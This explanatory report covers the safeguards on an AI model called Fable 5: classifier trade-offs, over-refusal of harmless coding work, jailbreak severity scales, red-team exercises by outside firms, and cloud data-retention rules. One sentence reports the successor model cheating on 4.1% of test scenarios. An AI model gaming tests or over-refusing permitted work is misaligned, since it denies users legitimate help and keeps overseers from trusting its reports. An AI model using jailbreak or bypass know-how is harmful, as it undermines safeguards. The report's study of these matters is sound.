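Anthropic has not published the rates needed to calculate the effect of the stricter classifier, but a hypothetical example illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A looser classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the benign ones, while a stricter one catches 99% and wrongly flags 5%.

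| | Looser classifier | Stricter classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked, out of 1,000 | 950 | 990 |
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 10 |
| Benign requests blocked, out of 999,000 | 9,990 | 49,950 |
| Harmful requests as a share of all blocks | 8.7% | 1.9% |

The stricter classifier catches 40 more harmful requests, which cuts missed attacks by four fifths, but it also blocks 39,960 more harmless requests, or 999 for each extra catch. A programmer using the service would see five times as many interruptions, and about 98 in every 100 blocks would stop a harmless request.

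The refusal quality score that Saebo and colleagues use can't be used to choose between the two classifiers because it is 0.94 for both (0.99 + 0.95 − 1 for the looser one and 0.95 + 0.99 − 1 for the stricter one). The choice depends on how much more harm a missed attack does than a needless block. In this example, the stricter classifier is worth using only if a missed attack does more than 999 times as much harm.

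That threshold depends on how common attacks are. If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful, the stricter classifier would catch 400 more of them and wrongly block 39,600 more harmless ones, or 99 for each extra harmful request caught. A company could therefore justify a strict classifier on a service that attracts many attackers and a looser one on a service used mainly by schools, even if both used the same model.

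Fallback makes false positives less disruptive because the user still gets an answer from Opus 4.8. Blocking the exploit demonstration in Amazon's report in Fable 5 does little to stop attackers if other models can also write it, as Anthropic says. By Anthropic's account, the new classifier made Fable 5 more irritating to use for a small gain in security. Its main benefit to the company and its customers was that the government let the model return.

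### What the government required

No public document sets a standard that Fable 5 had to meet for approval, whether a block rate, a set of tests or a limit on the severity of known jailbreaks. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Lutnick's 26 June letter cited "significant progress" in the talks and Anthropic's commitment to work on protocols and standards for security assessments. When he announced the approval on X four days later, he gave the aims as agreement across the government and American leadership in AI, and mentioned no test result. The over-99% figure is Anthropic's description of its product, and nobody outside the talks can tell whether 95% would have been enough.

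The classifier was neither clearly a government requirement nor purely company policy. The export-control order did not mention classifiers, and Reuters' account of the 30 June letter does not include one among Anthropic's commitments. But Anthropic designed the classifier while its main product was off the market and Commerce officials were deciding when the product could return. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the added safeguards as part of an agreement with the government.

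Anthropic set out its commitments more fully in its own announcement on 30 June. Before releasing a model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give government evaluators early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to work with the evaluators. When it learns of a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will investigate quickly, notify officials, and share the new safeguards for the government to test. It will also give officials its reports on malicious activity before publishing them.

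Anthropic also promised teams and computing power for joint research with the government, and help developing a voluntary industry-wide security standard. These promises partly extended nearly two years of joint testing. None of them includes a number that outsiders could use to check Anthropic's performance. The commitments carry more weight than an ordinary company policy because Lutnick can reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks the ones in his letter.

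*Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that if governments intervene in releases, companies need a predictable process and standards they know in advance. Anthropic also wants binding rules that apply equally to all developers of advanced models. A fixed threshold would have drawbacks, since a company could tune its classifier to the official test and attackers could concentrate on whatever the test left out. But without one, the next developer in Anthropic's position cannot know how strict its classifier must be, and has good reason to block too much.

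### A severity scale for jailbreaks

In the same announcement, Anthropic blamed part of the June confusion on the lack of an agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Without one, developers had no common standard for deciding which reports to handle first, and governments had none for deciding when to act. Anthropic proposed a severity scale, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. In July it published an early draft, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), with levels from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

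The draft scores a jailbreak on four points:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. Output that significantly speeds up experts scores highest.
- Breadth is how many different attack tasks the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
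- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

Assessors add the scores to get a provisional level. They can raise it if, for example, the jailbreak has exposed a serious new flaw in widely used software or the developer has no quick fix, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is level 0, however broad or easy to use it is.

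Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would rate as severe. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so an attacker would gain nothing from it.

Under this rule, the Amazon finding would probably be level 0 if Anthropic's comparison with other models is correct. That rating would have indicated to Lutnick that there was no emergency. It would not have reflected the officials' worry about what else the technique might produce. The draft partly allows for this by letting assessors raise the level when they think the score understates the risk, but that relies on the kind of judgement over which Anthropic and the government disagreed in June.

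The baseline moves with other models, so a jailbreak of a well-protected model also scores lower when attackers can already use another company's model with weaker safeguards. FAR.AI's results suggest this could happen often, although a cheap jailbreak of Grok 4.5 matters only for tasks that Grok can do as well as Fable 5. The rule makes sense for deciding which reported jailbreak to fix first, but it would be a poor way to judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough, because the company could get a better score without improving them.

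Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also describes the Amazon jailbreak as minor at most, but expresses concern about Anthropic writing the standard that the whole industry may have to use to judge such cases. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that would have rated its worst public incident as trivial. Outside scrutiny would help, as would involving competitors.

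In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Kumari, in *Explained*, the forum's members include Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which Anthropic had not named as a drafting partner. The framework closely resembles Anthropic's draft, but Tom's Hardware, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, could not confirm that one led to the other.

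The Forum scores jailbreaks from 0 to 3 on capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, and combines the scores into a rating from low to critical. A 3 for capability gain means the jailbroken model performs about as well as it would without safeguards. A 3 for scope requires the same technique to work, without redesign, in at least two unrelated kinds of attack. Capability gain again limits the overall rating. The Forum says a jailbreak with a zero can still be harmful, but is a matter for ordinary security practice. It is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then, so there is still no settled industry standard.

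Anthropic has said it will start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 through a programme it has opened on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

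### Fable 5.1 and later models

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and changed its classifiers to let anyone use the model to find vulnerabilities in source code, which it had already allowed in Claude Opus 5. The classifiers still block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have their own source code, whereas someone who has only the compiled program is more likely to be an attacker. Finding vulnerabilities was part of what Amazon reported in June, and Fable 5.1 will now do it openly for any user who supplies the source code.

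Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, the same model without the cyber safeguards, suggest that allowing it to find vulnerabilities added little risk. In a test on open-source software, Mythos 5.1 found a vulnerability in 78.7% of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4%, so the stronger model had no advantage on this measure. It was much better at writing exploits. Given known crashes in an old version of Firefox, Mythos 5.1 wrote 245 working exploits in 250 attempts, and Opus 5 wrote 131. The classifiers still block exploit development, which is where the model could help an attacker most.

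Fable 5.1 retains a wide safety margin because it is better at hacking. Anthropic says it produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch but more than Opus 5, and told users of its coding tool to expect around 60% fewer interruptions per session, as Logan Kelly reports on the blog of the software vendor Waxell. Anthropic also offers business customers Claude Security, a product in which Mythos 5.1 scans their code and suggests fixes for a person to review. Customers get some of the stronger model's defensive benefits but can't give it arbitrary instructions.

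Anthropic hired outside firms to try to break the new safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, but did not get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone or find a universal jailbreak. It reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that these relied on help Anthropic's policy allows or on a weaker model for the critical steps. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to ask the model 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful information on two, both dual-use. These results come from Anthropic's own account of the tests.

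The company found no critical jailbreak in Fable 5.1 but still says a successful one is possible, though extremely difficult. Claude Fable 5.2 was out by early December. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan found Fable 5.2 cheated on 4.1% of test scenarios. That figure measures how the model behaves when left to work alone, not how well its classifiers stop attackers.

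## How Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry applied the restrictions

Anthropic could change its own service within hours, but many businesses buy Claude through a cloud platform instead. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft had to apply restrictions set by the government or Anthropic, each using its own software, contracts and billing.

Google Cloud, like AWS, sells two versions of Claude, one operated by Anthropic and the other by Google. According to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, Google invoices customers of the version it operates, sets their usage limits and governs how their data is handled.

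### Withdrawal and return

Lutnick addressed the order to Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* carries AWS's announcement that Anthropic had then asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions. Anthropic's other models stayed available. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a log of service outages, records that AWS posted the notice at 01:26 UTC on 13 June (9:26pm on 12 June in Washington), about four hours after the letter arrived.

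In the notice, AWS described the withdrawal as support for Anthropic's compliance and did not say that it was under an order itself. The distinction made no practical difference to Bedrock customers. The State of AI, an online publication, reports that Microsoft's services lost the models in the same way and that paying businesses lost access at the same moment as free users. This secondary account is consistent with Anthropic's decision to block everyone.

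Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, and the cloud platforms were to follow "as quickly as possible", according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026).

Bedrock restored at least some access within hours. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), by Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Claude, describes a test at 2:50am Washington time on 1 July. A request through Bedrock's US route got an answer. Requests through the global route failed, and one of the two endpoints (the web addresses to which customers' software sends requests) returned an error indicating that the model did not exist. The test covered only availability, not whether Bedrock's copy of Fable 5 had the new classifier.

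The table compares the versions that the cloud companies sell under their own names. A company may still have documented a point marked "not established".

| | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud (Google-managed) | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access ended | 12 June, Washington time, at Anthropic's request | After the 12 June order; exact time not established | Reportedly at the same time as elsewhere |
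| Access returned | 1 July through the US route | Date not established | Date not established |
| Who runs the classifiers | Not documented; Anthropic designs them | Not established | Not established |
| What a blocked request returns | HTTP 200 with a stop reason of "refusal" | A refusal, according to Anthropic | A refusal, according to Anthropic |
| Who stores the traffic | Anthropic at launch, AWS now | Google, for up to 30 days | Not established; Anthropic's 30-day rule applies |
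| Who reviews it | Anthropic at launch, AWS now | Not established | Not established |
| How the customer consents | Changes a retention setting | Accepts a contract addendum for each project | Not established |

AWS describes the classifiers as part of Fable 5 and does not say which company operates them. The model runs on AWS's infrastructure, so AWS probably hosts the classifiers too, but Anthropic trained them and decides what they should stop.

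### What a blocked request returns

When one program calls another over the internet, the reply carries a three-digit status code. A code of 200 means the request succeeded, while codes in the 400s and 500s indicate errors. When Bedrock's classifiers block a request, the reply still has code 200. Its "stop_reason" field contains the word "refusal", and another field gives the category of the block.

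AWS had documented this format by 11 June, so it came from Anthropic's original safeguards, not from the export-control order. Software written for earlier Claude models could easily miss it. Software that checks only the status code treats the block as a success and may show the user an empty answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that monitoring based on error rates never detects refusals, and advises customers to count them separately.

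Anthropic uses five named categories:

- "cyber" covers requests that could enable cyber harm, such as writing malware or exploits.
- "bio" covers dangerous biological methods.
- "frontier_llm" covers help with building competing AI models.
- "reasoning_extraction" covers attempts to make the model write out its internal reasoning.
- "general_harms" covers everything else that Anthropic's usage policy forbids.

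Some refusals fit no category, so the field is empty. Anthropic tells developers to show users the accompanying explanation but not to write software that depends on its wording, because that can change.

A classifier can also stop an answer partway through. Anthropic tells customers to discard the incomplete text, so software that shows answers as they arrive must be able to remove what it has already displayed.

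### Who pays for a refusal

At launch, AWS charged nothing for a Bedrock request if a classifier blocked it before the model began to answer. If the block came midway through the answer, AWS charged for the tokens produced up to that point. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and the unit in which companies price AI use.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* gives Fable 5's price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If a programmer sends 200,000 tokens of code for review and the cyber classifier blocks the request at once, the programmer pays nothing. If it blocks the answer after 2,000 tokens, under Anthropic's rules the programmer pays $2.00 for the input and $0.10 for the partial output, a total of $2.10 for an answer that has to be discarded.

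Anthropic has since made the rule stricter, and as of September 2026 it charges for "bio", "frontier_llm" and "reasoning_extraction" refusals even when the model has produced nothing. It wants to make large-scale attempts to bypass the safeguards more expensive, and it chose categories in which it measures few false positives. Cyber refusals that come before any output are still free, which suggests that Anthropic's cyber classifier still blocks enough harmless work that a charge would fall heavily on ordinary programmers. Attackers probing the classifier also pay nothing for these refusals, although each attempt counts against the account's usage limit.

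Anthropic says these rules apply on every platform, but AWS's pages contradict each other. In early November, AWS's *Anthropic*, its overview of Claude models on Bedrock, still said that AWS charges nothing for any refusal before the model starts, at least on the bedrock-mantle endpoint. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* says the charge depends on the category. Cyber requests are free under both versions, but a biology company can't tell from these pages what it will pay.

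### Fallback on Claude.ai and on Bedrock

On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the fallback model answers automatically when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5. Bedrock customers have to set this up. AWS suggested otherwise on launch day, when it announced that harmful prompts would "fall back to receive a response from Opus 4.8" and that customers would then pay only Opus prices. But in its technical documentation from the same week, AWS tells customers to expect a refusal and handle it themselves.

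Anthropic now offers automatic fallback to businesses that use its own API or the version of Claude that it operates on Google Cloud. If the customer adds one setting to a request, Anthropic's system passes the request, when blocked, to the model it recommends for that category. The reply names the model that answered. For about an hour afterwards, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the weaker fallback model.

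On Bedrock, the customer's own software has to resend a refused request. Anthropic supplies code that does this on any platform, and developers can also write their own. Anthropic warns that every part of a program needs to handle refusals this way, including background tasks and any smaller agents the main agent starts. A program that handles refusals only in its main chat window can still fail when one of its agents is blocked.

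As a result, someone who asks a borderline question on Claude.ai gets an answer from Opus 4.8, while someone who asks the same question through a company's internal assistant, built on Bedrock without a retry, may get no answer. This difference adds little security, because an attacker on Bedrock can send the question directly to Opus 4.8.

### Fallback credits

Resending a blocked request to another model can be expensive because each model has its own prompt cache. In a long conversation, a model would otherwise have to process all the earlier text again with every new message, so the provider stores the processed text in a cache and charges less to read it than to write it. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5 and the conversation moves to Opus 4.8, the customer has to pay to write the whole conversation into a second cache.

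AWS now offers a beta feature that refunds this cost. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* sets out the steps:

1. The customer's software includes a flag in its request to Fable 5 to ask for credits.
2. If a classifier blocks the request and the conversation was already in the cache, the refusal contains a one-time credit token, a string of characters that works like a voucher.
3. The software resends the conversation to an approved fallback model within five minutes and attaches the credit token.
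4. AWS charges only for the new text, not for caching the old conversation again.

The resent conversation has to match the blocked one exactly, except that it may add the partial answer Fable 5 had already written so that the fallback model can continue from there. If the credit token has expired or the text differs, Bedrock returns an error, and the software has to retry without the credit.

The credit doesn't pay for the answer or cancel the charge for an answer that a classifier stopped midway. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists the feature as a beta on Google Cloud and Foundry too, so customers of all three platforms can avoid the double charge, but only if a developer has set it up.

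### Data retention modes on Bedrock

Anthropic's rules for Covered Models require traffic to be stored so that reviewers can search it for patterns of misuse. In its launch post of 9 June, AWS said that Anthropic required 30 days' retention of prompts and outputs, as well as human review. The retention requirement was therefore Anthropic's, not the US government's, and it predates the order of 12 June.

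Bedrock customers consent to this through a setting that AWS calls the data retention mode. AWS's *Data retention* defines four modes, which run from the strictest to the most permissive:

| Mode | What the customer allows |
|---|---|
| none | AWS may not store prompts or outputs, or share them with the model's developer |
| default | The model's usual policy applies; AWS may store data for safety purposes, but the developer does not receive it |
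| aws_review | AWS may store the data and have its own staff review it |
| provider_data_share | Originally, AWS could share the data with the developer; now a legacy setting that has the same effect as aws_review |

Each model has a minimum mode. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 need at least aws_review, while Opus 4.8 accepts every mode, including none. The mode is a permission and does not by itself cause AWS to store anything. If a company chooses aws_review to use Fable 5, AWS still keeps nothing from its Opus 4.8 traffic, because Opus 4.8 doesn't require retention.

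A company can set the mode for its whole account in one AWS region, such as Northern Virginia, or for a single project. A fifth value, "inherit", means that the project or account has no setting of its own and takes the next one up. Bedrock finds the mode that applies, called the effective mode, with this rule:

effective mode = first value that is not "inherit" in the order project → account → model default

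For example, a law firm might set its account to "none" because it wants no stored copies of client documents. If one of its teams creates a project and leaves the mode on "inherit", Bedrock uses the account's "none" setting and checks no further settings. The team can't use Fable 5, which needs aws_review or higher, but it can still use Opus 4.8, which accepts "none".

| Project | Account | Effective mode | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
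|---|---|---|---|---|
| inherit | none | none | Unavailable | Runs, nothing stored |
| aws_review | none | aws_review | Runs, traffic stored for up to 30 days | Runs, nothing stored |
| none | aws_review | none | Unavailable | Runs, nothing stored |
| inherit | inherit | model default | Unavailable until the customer opts in | Runs, nothing stored |

A cautious company would probably want the arrangement in the second row, where one approved team uses Fable 5 and everyone else stays on zero retention. But projects exist only on the bedrock-mantle endpoint, and AWS lists Fable 5.1 there only in one US government region. Most customers who want to limit the newer model to one team therefore need a separate AWS account for that team.

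A retention problem produces a visible failure, unlike a classifier block. The model list on bedrock-mantle shows Fable 5 as unavailable, along with the mode responsible, while requests on the other endpoint, bedrock-runtime, fail with an error. On 1 July, a request from Tokyo by Classmethod's engineer failed because the mode there was "default". AWS applies the setting by region, so opting in for Virginia does not opt a company in for Tokyo.

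Administrators can also prevent employees from changing the mode. AWS publishes two sample rules for this, both of which make Fable 5 unavailable. One forbids every mode except "none" across an organisation, and the other allows AWS to store data but not to have people review it.

### From Anthropic's reviewers to Amazon's

At launch, Fable 5 ran on Bedrock only in provider_data_share mode. AWS warned that once customers opted in, their data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* notes that the developer of every earlier Bedrock model never saw customers' prompts, and that companies had relied on this promise when their lawyers and security teams approved the service.

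AWS still required provider_data_share on 26 July, more than three weeks after Fable 5 returned. By 1 September, when AWS announced Fable 5.1, it required aws_review instead, under which Amazon's staff review the traffic and the data stays inside AWS's boundary. AWS now says it does not share Bedrock customers' content with model developers. Customers who had agreed to sharing don't need to change anything, because Bedrock treats their old setting as permission for AWS to review the traffic.

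AWS does not explain the change in its documentation, but business customers had objected to the June policy, and The Stack, a technology news site, reports that it had put some of them off.

Under the current rules, AWS keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days and runs automated checks on it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* limits any human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged, but its page on retention modes allows AWS to review any request. The rule is stricter than the one for OpenAI's closed models on the same platform, for which AWS keeps only flagged traffic. A customer who uses those models and never triggers a classifier therefore has no traffic stored for abuse detection.

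Google Cloud imposes the same condition through a contract. *Abuse monitoring* lists a retention period of up to 30 days for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and attributes the requirement to Anthropic. Before using the model, a customer must accept the *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* for each project and confirm that the person accepting it has authority to bind the organisation. On AWS, an engineer with the right permissions can opt the company in with a single command. Google's addendum was in place by 28 May, before Fable 5 existed as a product.

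### Exemptions and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Some customers can avoid the stored copy. AWS evaluates requests for zero data retention separately for each account and model, but Anthropic decides who is eligible for it on Claude models. For an approved account, the modes that Fable 5 accepts include "none". Between May and late August, Google Cloud also added an exception to its addendum for customers who have a written agreement with Google.

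The main route is now Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which Anthropic announced alongside Fable 5.1. The customer keeps prompts and outputs in cloud storage that it controls, and Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of them for signs of serious misuse or stolen login details. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, warnings go to the customer, whose own staff investigate, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything.

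Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that Anthropic plans equivalent controls for Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry. Anthropic doesn't charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage. Wells Fargo, an American bank that helped shape the programme, can keep its logs under its own encryption keys.

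EFS works best when the customer is honest. If a thief uses a bank's stolen password to write malware, the bank will want the warning and act on it. If the customer is the attacker, the warning goes to the attacker, and the protection then depends on how carefully Anthropic decides who is eligible and on the real-time classifiers, which EFS leaves in place.

Anthropic is introducing the programme in stages. Until the customer-controlled storage is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock with zero retention until 31 December 2026. AWS limits this to internal use, which appears to exclude a company's public products. AWS says it will then resume keeping all traffic for up to 30 days. A bank using Fable 5.1 under this temporary exemption would therefore lose zero retention if the customer-controlled storage is not ready by that date.

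### Customers with confidentiality duties

A hospital, bank or law firm may have promised its patients or clients to control who sees their information. The launch rule put such promises in doubt in three ways, according to InfoQ:

- Anthropic became a sub-processor, which is a company that handles personal data on behalf of another supplier. Customers had to amend their data processing agreements, update their lists of suppliers and check their legal basis for each use.
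- American hospitals need a contract called a business associate agreement before they pass patient records to a supplier. Many had one with AWS that covered Bedrock, but it was unclear whether it extended to Anthropic.
- European companies worried about the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when the data is stored abroad.

The concern about American law is valid, but it exists with or without the sharing rule, because Amazon is also an American company subject to the same law. Storing the data with AWS instead of Anthropic has some benefit because fewer companies hold it, but American authorities could still obtain it.

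The change to aws_review largely solves the extra-supplier problem on Bedrock, but it does not help customers who have promised that nobody will keep a copy or that no outsider will read one. Forrester notes that, for this model, the requirement overrode the zero-retention agreements that some customers already had with Anthropic.

On 11 June AWS listed a European route for Fable 5 that kept requests within Europe, and it also offered the model entirely within its Stockholm region. By 26 July its documentation no longer listed either option, and European customers could reach the model only through the global route, which can send a request to any part of the world. AWS stores the retained copy in the region that processes the request, so a German company that agreed to 30 days' retention might have its data stored in Virginia or Tokyo. Fable 5.1 also has no European route. AWS doesn't explain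 the change in its documentation, and nothing indicates that the government required it.

Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher quoted by InfoQ, also complained that AWS introduced the sharing option at the same time as the models, without warning security teams. The command to change the setting on bedrock-mantle appears in a different log source from ordinary Bedrock activity, so a company's existing alarms might not detect an employee turning it on. Some customers opted in during the three days before the shutdown. InfoQ advised them to opt out while Fable 5 was unavailable so that their permission would not still be in place when it came back.

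Customers who can't accept retention can stay on Opus 4.8, but they give up the abilities for which they might have wanted Fable 5. A law firm summarising contracts poses almost no risk of cyber misuse, yet its traffic falls under the same rule as everyone else's. Searching for patterns across many exchanges is a good reason to store more than the flagged requests, but a weaker reason to treat a known law firm like an anonymous new account. Anthropic has partly accepted this by creating EFS.

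### One restriction, several versions

Withdrawing the model was easy to do consistently because Anthropic could make the same yes-or-no request to every platform. The conditions for using an available model can vary much more. AWS, Google and Microsoft must all meet Anthropic's retention requirement, but they can differ on who consents, who reads the flagged traffic and where the copy is stored.

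Customers can choose a platform based on these differences. A hospital that already has a contract with Amazon might prefer Bedrock because Amazon does the reviewing. Competition could push platforms towards lighter monitoring, since customers rarely ask to have their prompts reviewed. Anthropic limits this effect by setting a minimum level of monitoring for all platforms and deciding which Claude customers qualify for an exemption.

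Divided monitoring also makes it harder to spot attacks that span both services. At launch, Anthropic could have compared suspicious activity on Bedrock with activity on its own service, but AWS now holds the Bedrock traffic and does not share it. If an attacker did half of a job through Bedrock and half through Anthropic, each company's reviewers would see only part of it. AWS could still warn Anthropic about an attacker without sharing any prompts, but its pages on retention and abuse detection describe no such arrangement.

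Anthropic promised the Commerce Department that it would report malicious activity, but for traffic on Bedrock it now depends on Amazon's reviewers to notice that activity.

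## What the restrictions did to Fable 5's quality and usability

Anthropic's classifiers could leave a Fable 5 user with no answer, or with a weaker one from Opus 4.8. They could also make the model hard to rely on, because users seldom knew beforehand which requests would trigger them. The main figures, on how often the classifiers fire and how the switch to Opus 4.8 affects test scores, come from Anthropic, which built the safeguards. The evidence about reliability is mostly individual accounts.

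### How often the classifiers fired

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, it said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in the rest. It based this on early data, and did not define a session or say how many it had counted.

This figure counts every session in which a classifier fired, whether it stopped a criminal or a student, so it is not a false positive rate. It is also an average over all users, most of whom have no reason to ask about exploits or viruses. Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 sessions involve security work, and the classifiers interrupt 30 of those and 15 of the other 960. The overall rate is then 4.5%, which fits Anthropic's claim, but three quarters of the security sessions lose Fable 5 at some point.

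AWS warned Bedrock customers that refusal rates on Fable 5 were "materially higher" than on earlier Claude models, but gave no number.

There is conflicting evidence about false positives after the model's return on 1 July. Anthropic had said that the new classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often. But Guille Ojeda of Caylent, a consultancy that helps companies use AWS, reports that his team saw a "significant decrease" in false positives after the return. In the team's first trials, Fable 5 had handed over to Opus several times on subjects unrelated to the safeguards. Ojeda gives no counts and does not describe the tasks, and Caylent is a commercial partner of both AWS and Anthropic. In the same article, he repeats that routine coding and debugging set off the new classifier rather often.

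Both accounts could be true if Caylent's tests contained little of the code the new classifier targets. Anthropic's statement is the better evidence about ordinary programming, because the company had no reason to exaggerate a defect in its own product.

### Why long tasks meet more blocks

On Claude.ai, a session may consist of one question and one answer. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, whenever the model needs to read a file or run a test, the software does so and sends the result back as a new request. One instruction from a programmer can therefore set off hundreds of requests, and the classifiers screen all of them.

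In *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, published on a personal site, cozypet objects to the 5% figure because two customers with the same share of interrupted sessions can have very different experiences, and because Anthropic promotes Fable 5 for the long tasks that expose it most to the classifiers.

If p is the chance that a classifier blocks any one request and n is the number of requests in a session, the chance of at least one block is:

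1 − (1 − p)^n

The table uses an invented block rate of 0.1%, or one request in a thousand.

| Session | Requests (n) | Chance of at least one block |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat | 5 | 0.5% |
| Debugging a small program | 50 | 4.9% |
| Long coding task | 300 | 25.9% |
| Overnight run without supervision | 1,000 | 63.2% |

The classifier is equally accurate in every row. A session rate of 5% corresponds to a request rate of 5% if each session has one request, but only about 0.05% if each has 100. A company therefore can't work out from Anthropic's figure alone how often its own software will be blocked.

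The formula assumes that blocks are independent, but they probably cluster. Someone working on a password system will touch sensitive code repeatedly, while someone writing a children's game may never touch it. If a few sessions account for most of the blocks, the formula overstates how many sessions are interrupted and understates how often those few are interrupted.

How often the safeguards intervene depends on the type of work. Anthropic ran Fable 5 five times on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a programming benchmark in which a model works by typing commands into a computer. In 20.9% of the 445 trials (about 93), a safeguard refused and Opus 4.8 finished the task. That is more than four times the share of sessions Anthropic reported for its users. The two samples differ, since many users only chat, but the benchmark is closer to how professional programmers use the model.

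Blocks can also come late in a task. Anthropic tested the classifiers on ExploitBench, which asks a model to write exploits for known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns, even though the whole task was forbidden from the start. An honest user whose work starts to look suspicious may also lose the model well into a task, leaving another model to finish the code.

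### The weaker answer from Opus 4.8

The benchmarks in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 give a rough measure of how much performance is lost to fallback. They cover Mythos 5, the underlying model without the classifiers; Fable 5, the public version; and Opus 4.8, the fallback model. Anthropic ran these tests in June, before it added the stricter classifier.

| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 with fallback | Opus 4.8 |
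|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (changes to real software projects) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (an easier set of the same kind) | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

With the classifiers active, Fable 5 kept nearly all of its 11-point lead over Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, rerouting a fifth of the trials cut its lead from 5.3 points to 1.6.

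Fable 5 lost 3.7 points, more than the fallback rate would suggest. If the rerouted trials had been a random sample and Opus 4.8 had done them from the beginning, the loss would have been 20.9% of 5.3 points, or 1.1 points. The classifiers may have fired mostly on tasks where Opus 4.8 is especially weak, or changing models partway through a task may itself lower the score. Some of the difference may also be chance, because scores from 445 trials can easily vary by a few points.

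Fable 5.1 shows a similar loss on a newer version of the test. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, it scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Claude Opus 5, a less restricted model, scored 52.3%, so the safeguards cut the lead over Opus 5 from 8.6 points to 3.5.

Anthropic sends Fable 5.1's blocked biology tasks to Opus 5, but its blocked cyber tasks to the older Opus 4.8. Its exploit tests suggest why. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 produced a working exploit in 8.8% of trials and Opus 5 in about half, so falling back to Opus 5 would give attackers much of the capability the classifier is meant to block. The drawback is that each improvement in Fable widens the gap between the model users pay for and the one that handles their blocked cyber tasks.

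### When no answer comes back

The June scores above include the work that Opus 4.8 did after a block. Businesses that use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API or Bedrock get this fallback only if they set it up. Otherwise, their software receives a refusal.

On Terminal-Bench, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials hit a refusal and would have scored nothing without fallback. Even if Fable 5 had succeeded in all the remaining trials, it would have scored only 79.1%, below Opus 4.8's 82.7%. If it had succeeded in 88% of them, as Mythos 5 did overall, it would have scored about 70%. A company that moved command-line work from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 without writing a retry could have paid more for worse results.

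In its own comparisons, Anthropic scores some tasks as zero when its safeguards intervene. It did this for both Fable models on OSWorld 2.0 and for Fable 5 on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards probably lower the Fable models' scores. The effect on business workflows may be small. Fable 5 scored 17.4% in June and 17.1% in September, when its blocked tasks counted as zero, although the two runs may have differed in other ways.

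### Not knowing which model will answer

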